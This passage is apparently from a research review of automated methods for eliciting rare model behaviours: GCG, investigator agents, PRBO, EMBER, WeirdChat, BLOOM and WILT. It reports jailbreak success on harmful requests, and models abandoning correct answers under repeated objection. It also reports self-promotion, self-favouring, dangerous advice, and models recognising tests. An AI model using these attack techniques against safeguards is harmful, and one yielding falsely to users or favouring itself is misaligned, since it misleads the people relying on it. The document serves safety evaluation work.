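Jones and colleagues criticise optimisation for two opposite errors. An optimiser can find failures "too rare to ever come up in practice", as in the three-token example. It can also miss failures that matter, because it searches the wrong part of the input or gets stuck before reaching the best prompt.

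The objection that optimised prompts are rare is sound for accidental use but much weaker for deliberate use. GCG's universal suffixes would have had a negligible probability in any sample of conversations from before July 2023, so a forecast based on those conversations would have left them out. Once they were published, anyone could paste them into a prompt. The objection that optimisation misses failures is better supported, since GCG failed in all twenty searches for a hidden preference, but it also applies to forecasting.

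Extreme value theory extrapolates a smooth tail, so it can miss a planted or accidental trigger that lies outside that tail. For example, if a model writes limericks only after one particular nonsense word, its elicitation probabilities on ordinary requests would show nothing unusual. A line through the ten highest scores would then predict a low risk however many queries the developer tested, unless one of them contained the word. An optimiser might also miss the word, but it has a chance of finding it if the score starts to rise as the prompt gets closer to it.

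Forecasting is better for deciding whether a model is ready for ordinary use at a certain scale, because it gives a number that the developer can later check against what happens. For a model that attackers will probe, or one whose weights will be public, a single successful search that took little compute is more informative than a low forecast. The two methods can also be combined. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack queries for a fixed amount of compute. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, they were correct 79% of the time.

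After a search succeeds, an evaluator can also measure how often similar prompts produce the same behaviour. They might take the prompt that produced a limerick, generate 1,000 rewordings that ordinary users could plausibly send, and estimate the elicitation probability of each. If only the exact string works, it is unlikely to cause accidental failures. If 50 of the rewordings also work, people may run into the failure by chance, but turning that 5% into a rate in use still requires knowing how often people send such requests. Gibberish suffixes rarely have natural rewordings to test, which is one reason to search for readable prompts. Some models trained to write readable prompts also provide bounds on how often a behaviour occurs.

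## Searches that look for natural prompts

A natural prompt that triggers a rare behaviour is more useful to a developer than gibberish that does the same. Suppose one search finds that a model trained to decline requests for verse writes a limerick after twenty tokens of gibberish, and another finds that it writes one when asked how to descale a teapot. Both prompts show that the model can write limericks, but an ordinary user might send the question about descaling and trigger the failure by accident. A developer can also read the question, guess which part causes the limerick, and test the guess by changing a few words. Skapars and Manino add that developers can use realistic examples as training data, either to remove the behaviour or to improve a monitor that looks for it.

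Another advantage of readable prompts is that a language model can write them without gradients from the model under test, so an evaluator often needs only that model's replies or token probabilities. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the gradient-guided search over tokens and make it favour fluent text.

### Adding fluency to a token search

ARCA's perplexity term was an early attempt to find natural prompts. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) went further in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, with a harmless target. They wanted English sentences that translation programs translate badly, because the best programs now get almost identical scores on the standard tests.

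Their method, Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO), starts from a real sentence and replaces its tokens to minimise

predicted translation quality + 20 × fluency loss + 50 × cohesion loss

A model trained on human ratings predicts translation quality from the English text alone. The fluency loss is low when a grammar classifier rates the sentence as acceptable. The search keeps 50 versions of the sentence at a time, and the cohesion loss keeps them similar to one another. Like GCG, ATO ranks replacements by gradient and then computes the exact loss for a sample of them.

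ATO-Direct swaps only whole words. ATO-TwoPhase also allows word fragments, which at first produces nonsense. It then runs 40 more steps that minimise only the text's perplexity under Qwen2.5-72B. One sentence, about a report by the Iraq Study Group, became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

| Version of the text | Perplexity | Automatic translation score (0 to 1) | Grammar, rated by people (1 to 5) | Plausibility, rated by people (1 to 5) |
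|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Paraphrased by a model | 62.4 | 0.88 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Two words changed by a language model | 119.4 | 0.86 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| ATO-Direct | 224.9 | 0.86 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 68.5 | 0.82 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Measured by perplexity, the ATO-TwoPhase texts are as fluent as the originals, but people rated them lowest for both grammar and plausibility. People slightly preferred the ATO-Direct texts, whose perplexity is more than three times as high. Perplexity stopped being a good measure of fluency once the search was minimising it, just as a judge becomes less reliable when its scores guide a search. Kalikman and colleagues avoided this mistake with translation difficulty by measuring it with scores that the search didn't use.

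The simplest competing method was to ask Qwen2.5-72B to change two words so that a sentence became harder to translate. This lowered the automatic score as much as ATO-Direct did and kept the text much more natural. Human raters, however, saw no drop in translation quality with this method and a small drop with ATO, though the ratings cover only 25 source texts and the margins of error overlap. ATO also took about 204 hours of GPU time to produce 700 texts, or roughly 17 minutes each.

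Fluency constraints have had limited success with chat models as well. Skapars and Manino tested two token searches, BEAST and FLRT, because these produce more natural text than most. The resulting prompts were still easy to distinguish from anything a user would write.

### Language models that write the prompts

Skapars and Manino trace the practice of testing one language model with another back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez and colleagues, 2022). One model wrote test inputs, a second model answered them, and a classifier scored the results. In some versions, the first model was then trained with reinforcement learning to write inputs that scored higher.

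*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* develops this into a three-stage training procedure. The first stage is supervised training, which makes use of the fact that getting a reply to a prompt is easier than finding a prompt for a given reply. The researchers send the tested model many ordinary prompts and record its greedy replies. They then train a second language model, the investigator, to predict each prompt from its reply. In the first experiment they used a million pairs made from web text. An investigator trained this way writes prompts on the right subject, but they seldom make the desired reply likely.

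Preference training addresses that. For each target reply, the investigator writes several prompts, and a program computes the log-probability of the reply after each one, so no human ratings are needed. Training then makes the investigator more likely to write the higher-scoring prompt in each pair. However, the investigator tends to end up using a single strategy. Given the target "most inexhaustible source of magic", it learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the phrase itself. ARCA excluded such prompts with a rule against reusing the target's words.

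The last stage rewards prompts that earlier investigators would not have written. It uses a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimisation method, and repeats the preference training with the reward

log *p*(reply | prompt) − *λ* log *q*(prompt | reply)

where *p* is the tested model's probability and *q* is the probability that the earlier investigators, taken together, would write the prompt. Suppose *λ* is 0.5. A "repeat after me" prompt that produces the reply 90% of the time, and that earlier investigators write 10% of the time, gets a reward of about 1.0. A new prompt that works only 30% of the time, but that they would write once in 10,000 attempts, gets about 3.4. Later investigators therefore explore. One learned to start with a summary or heading that leads naturally into the target text.

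On the web text, preference training raised the average log-probability score from −1.23 to −0.92 but more than halved the prompts' entropy, a measure of their variety. A mixture of the investigators from all rounds had over three times the entropy of the first investigator. The mixture's average score was lower, at −1.15, but the best of several prompts from it scored higher than the best of several from preference training alone.

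When the evaluator describes the behaviour in words, the method first finds a reply that fits the description and then finds a prompt that produces it. Training the investigator directly on the judge's score worked significantly worse. This result supports ARCA's approach of treating the output as a separate variable.

The researchers tried this on 3,600 common misconceptions. One was that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls. The investigator generated a question about which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and Llama-3.1 8B answered that the cape's colour and movement stimulate the bull's instinct to charge. At least one of 25 prompts succeeded for 85.2% of the misconceptions. Supervised training alone had reached 81.7%, so the later stages added little here. Some successes are doubtful. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into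 vampires, the investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the model continued the story, which looks more like fiction than a false belief.

### The comparison with GCG

On AdvBench, the investigators made Llama-3.1 8B produce 98.8% of the harmful strings and comply with all 50 of the harmful requests tested. The researchers report GCG's 57% and 56% alongside these figures, but warn that the two sets aren't directly comparable. GCG's figures come from the 2023 experiments on Llama-2, which used different test items, and the 56% excludes GCG's more successful universal suffix. The investigators had 25 attempts per target, and the researchers acknowledge that the judge for the harmful requests gives some false positives. These results show that readable prompts can work very well, but not which method is the better optimiser.

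An investigator's results depend on its training data as well as on the tested model's weaknesses. The investigators' supervised training used WildChat, a collection of real conversations that may include users' own attempts to get round refusals, so some of their success may also have come from those attempts. When the researchers repeated the training with synthetic conversations, the investigator still succeeded on all 50 requests to Llama-3.1 8B, but the success rate of its prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 26% to 0%.

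### A lower bound on how often a behaviour occurs

Reinforcement learning struggles with rare behaviours because prompts rarely trigger them and so rarely earn a reward. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, developed the propensity bound (PRBO) in 2025 to address this problem, according to the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. Transluce describes PRBO on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* as a lower bound on how often, and how much, a model's responses satisfy criteria stated in ordinary language.

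Chowdhury (2025) calls PRBO a variational lower bound. Bounds of this type follow from importance sampling and one inequality. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the tested model gives reply *y* to a certain prompt, and let *s*(*y*) be the judge's score for that reply, from 0 to 1. The model's expected score is

*P* = Σ *p*(*y*) *s*(*y*) = Σ *q*(*y*) × [*p*(*y*) *s*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)]

where *q* is a second distribution, the proposal, that favours replies showing the behaviour. If the judge gives only 0 or 1, *P* is the elicitation probability. The right-hand side is an average over replies drawn from *q*. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality, and therefore

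log *P* ≥ average over replies from *q* of [log *p*(*y*) + log *s*(*y*) − log *q*(*y*)]

Suppose a question about teapots can lead to two limericks. The tested model writes limerick A with probability 0.0008 and limerick B with probability 0.0002, so *P* is 0.001. A proposal that writes each of them half the time gives a lower bound of 0.0008 on *P*. If it writes A four times as often as B, matching the tested model's proportions, the bound is exactly 0.001. A proposal that writes only limerick B gives a valid but loose bound of 0.0002.

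This gives the search a graded reward even when ordinary samples would almost never contain a limerick. The proposal is designed to write limericks, so the program only has to compute the probability the tested model assigns to them.

A low bound isn't evidence of safety, since the proposal may have missed the most likely form of the behaviour. With few samples, the estimated bound can also exceed the true value. The bound applies only to the investigator's own prompts, not to ordinary traffic.

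Transluce used PRBO to train investigators against open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and wanted the prompts to be realistic. In one example Chowdhury shared, Qwen-2.5 14B apparently endorsed cutting off a finger as a remedy for writer's block.

### Conversations of several turns

The investigators above send a single prompt. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies failures that can depend on earlier turns in a conversation, and compares methods by how much information they use from the tested model. Static tests and prompts from an untrained model use none. Offline methods learn from the tested model's replies to prompts collected in advance, as in the investigators' supervised stage. Online methods send their own prompts and learn from the replies.

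Their online method, EMBER, uses reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play the user. Qwen3-4B writes a general strategy before each message, which in one test raised its success rate from about 40% to almost 80%. The first of three tasks was to make a model abandon a correct answer. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly named Novak Djokovic as the men's champion at the 2021 Australian Open and kept that answer after one objection, but after a second it apologised and said Alexander Zverev had won. The second task was to make a model forget a preference the user had stated earlier, such as a dietary restriction. The third used harmful strings from AdvBench. The table averages the success rates over five open models.

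| Method | Abandons a correct answer | Forgets a preference | Writes a harmful string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static tests | 4.4% | 25.0% | – |
| Untrained model | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Offline training | 10.4% | 0% | 14.5% |
| EMBER, one message | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| EMBER, two messages | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

Huang and colleagues report average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% for the online approach, using the better version of EMBER for each model. On correct answers, the static tests found almost nothing in the four newer models. EMBER still found the problem in them, so a developer who relied on the static tests would have wrongly thought it solved. But on forgotten preferences the static tests did better than EMBER on average, because they caught 35% to 40% of cases on three of the models. That task had only 20 conversations, so neither method's figure is precise.

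EMBER needs a few thousand queries per task, while the offline method learned from 140,000 conversations. But an offline investigator can work on many tasks, and EMBER has to start again for each one. For the task about correct answers, EMBER trained on the same 73 opening questions that the researchers used to test it, so the 41.8% doesn't show how well its messages would work on new questions. When it trained on a single question, it still succeeded on about 30% of the set on average.

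EMBER also tends to converge on one pattern, such as a stock objection beginning "Wait a minute", and repeat it with small changes. This shows that the failure is systematic, but reveals little about the other ways users might cause it. Adding turns didn't reliably help. With two messages, the success rate on harmful strings fell by more than half, possibly because credit is hard to assign between the messages during training.

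### A catalogue of strange behaviour

In WeirdChat, Chowdhury and colleagues collected more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour from six open models, with over 175,000 annotated transcripts. They used a white-box search, which evolves prompts towards a chosen behaviour, and a black-box search, which generates and tests prompts in bulk. Each failure follows a single user message.

Many of the prompts are ordinary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian, which resembles the language switches that ARCA searched for in 2023. Another model answered a question about cleaning grout with a sexual suggestion. Some of the behaviours are dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm.

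The judge was Gemma 4 31B, which followed a list of yes-or-no questions for each behaviour. The searches soon exposed gaps in the questions. With an early version of the self-harm questions, the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. The researchers read what the searches had found, labelled it by hand, and had a language model revise the questions until the judge's verdicts consistently matched their own.

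After grouping similar prompts into patterns, the researchers sampled many new responses to estimate how often each pattern produced the behaviour. The rates ranged from 1% to nearly 100%. Because a search selected the prompts, these rates don't show how often the models misbehave in use. The number of patterns doesn't measure how safe a model is either, because it also depends on which behaviours the researchers looked for and how hard they searched.

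### BLOOM and WILT

BLOOM, the auditing program that WILT extends, is meant to measure a behaviour as well as find it. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) define the elicitation rate as the share of simulated conversations that the judge scores at least 7 out of 10. They tested 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour. They designed and produced these tests in a few days.

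To check BLOOM's measurements, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to show ten different quirks and compared them with the same models without the instructions. BLOOM distinguished the two for nine of the quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. The best judge's grades had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human labels, but this was measured on only 40 transcripts, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying that judge's mistakes.

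The results depend on which model plays the user. For a quirk in which a model grows steadily more enthusiastic, most of the models tested in that role produced a gap of about six points between the altered and ordinary versions, but GPT-5 produced a gap of one point. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 would have reported a lower rate and might have missed the quirk.

WILT scored higher than BLOOM in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, and it also changed how some models compared. On three behaviours, including dangerous medical advice, Qwen3.5-4B looked more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B under BLOOM, but the two were equally unsafe under WILT. A weak search can therefore mislead evaluators even if they only want to know which of two models is safer.

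WILT requires the tested model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also relies on the model showing the behaviour when instructed to. Gemma-4-E4B sometimes refused even then, which may be why no method raised its average grade for encouraging self-harm above 50%. As with BLOOM, the auditor can't test a scenario it never generates, and a capable model may recognise an artificial scenario as a test.

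### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Access to the tested model | Main cost | What the evaluator specifies | Prompts | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCA | Weights | Seconds per pair on GPT-2 | A string, or a score for each token | Mostly strange | Failures that need longer text |
| GCG | Weights | 256,000 exact tests in a full run | The opening of the answer | Request plus gibberish | Answers with another opening |
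| Investigator agents | Token probabilities | Training in advance, then 25 prompts per target | A string or a description | Readable | Strategies unlike the training data |
| EMBER | Replies | A few thousand queries per task | A rule or questions for a judge | Readable | Patterns other than the one it settles on |
| WeirdChat | Weights or replies | Testing prompts in bulk | Questions for a judge | Readable | Failures that take several turns |
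| BLOOM | Replies | Hundreds of conversations per behaviour | A description | Readable | Scenarios the auditor doesn't invent |
| WILT | Token probabilities | About eight times BLOOM's | A description | Readable | Same as BLOOM, and models that resist steering |

ARCA and GCG let an evaluator specify the exact tokens of the target output, and a program can check for an exact string without a judge. Searches for natural prompts can target behaviour that has no fixed wording, such as giving in to a false objection, but most then need a judge during the search, and the judge can make errors.

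The two kinds of search also miss different failures. If a nonsense word makes a model write limericks, a language model playing an ordinary user will probably never type it, but a token search could try it. A search over twenty tokens is unlikely to find the behaviour if it appears only after a long, friendly conversation about teapots. When the evaluator has the weights and doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect, it makes more sense to run both searches than to run either for twice as long.

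### What evaluators use in 2026

Recent accounts from laboratories and institutes mostly describe tests that vary whole scenarios or conversations, not individual tokens. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri, Anthropic's more open-ended auditing program, to discover a behaviour, and then BLOOM to measure how widespread it is. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model, identified it as the least inclined of four Claude models to favour itself when making decisions, and BLOOM ranked the four in the same order.

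Anthropic wrote in 2025 that long simulated tests of difficult or high-stakes situations were becoming a significant focus of its alignment research. These tests look for the most worrying actions a model might try, but don't estimate how often it would have the opportunity. A 2026 study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes failures by simulated agents as early warning signs, not real-world incidents.

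*Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, changed 12 features of a model's simulated environment and used a statistical model to estimate how much each one affected unsanctioned behaviour. This can show which circumstances make a behaviour more likely, which a single prompt found by search can't. OpenAI's replays of real conversations, described earlier, add evidence about ordinary use.

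Developers may run token searches without publishing them, so the absence of these searches from these accounts doesn't show that nobody uses them. Automated conversations haven't replaced human auditors either. Three of four human teams had won a hidden-objective game. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in only 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and that it tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.
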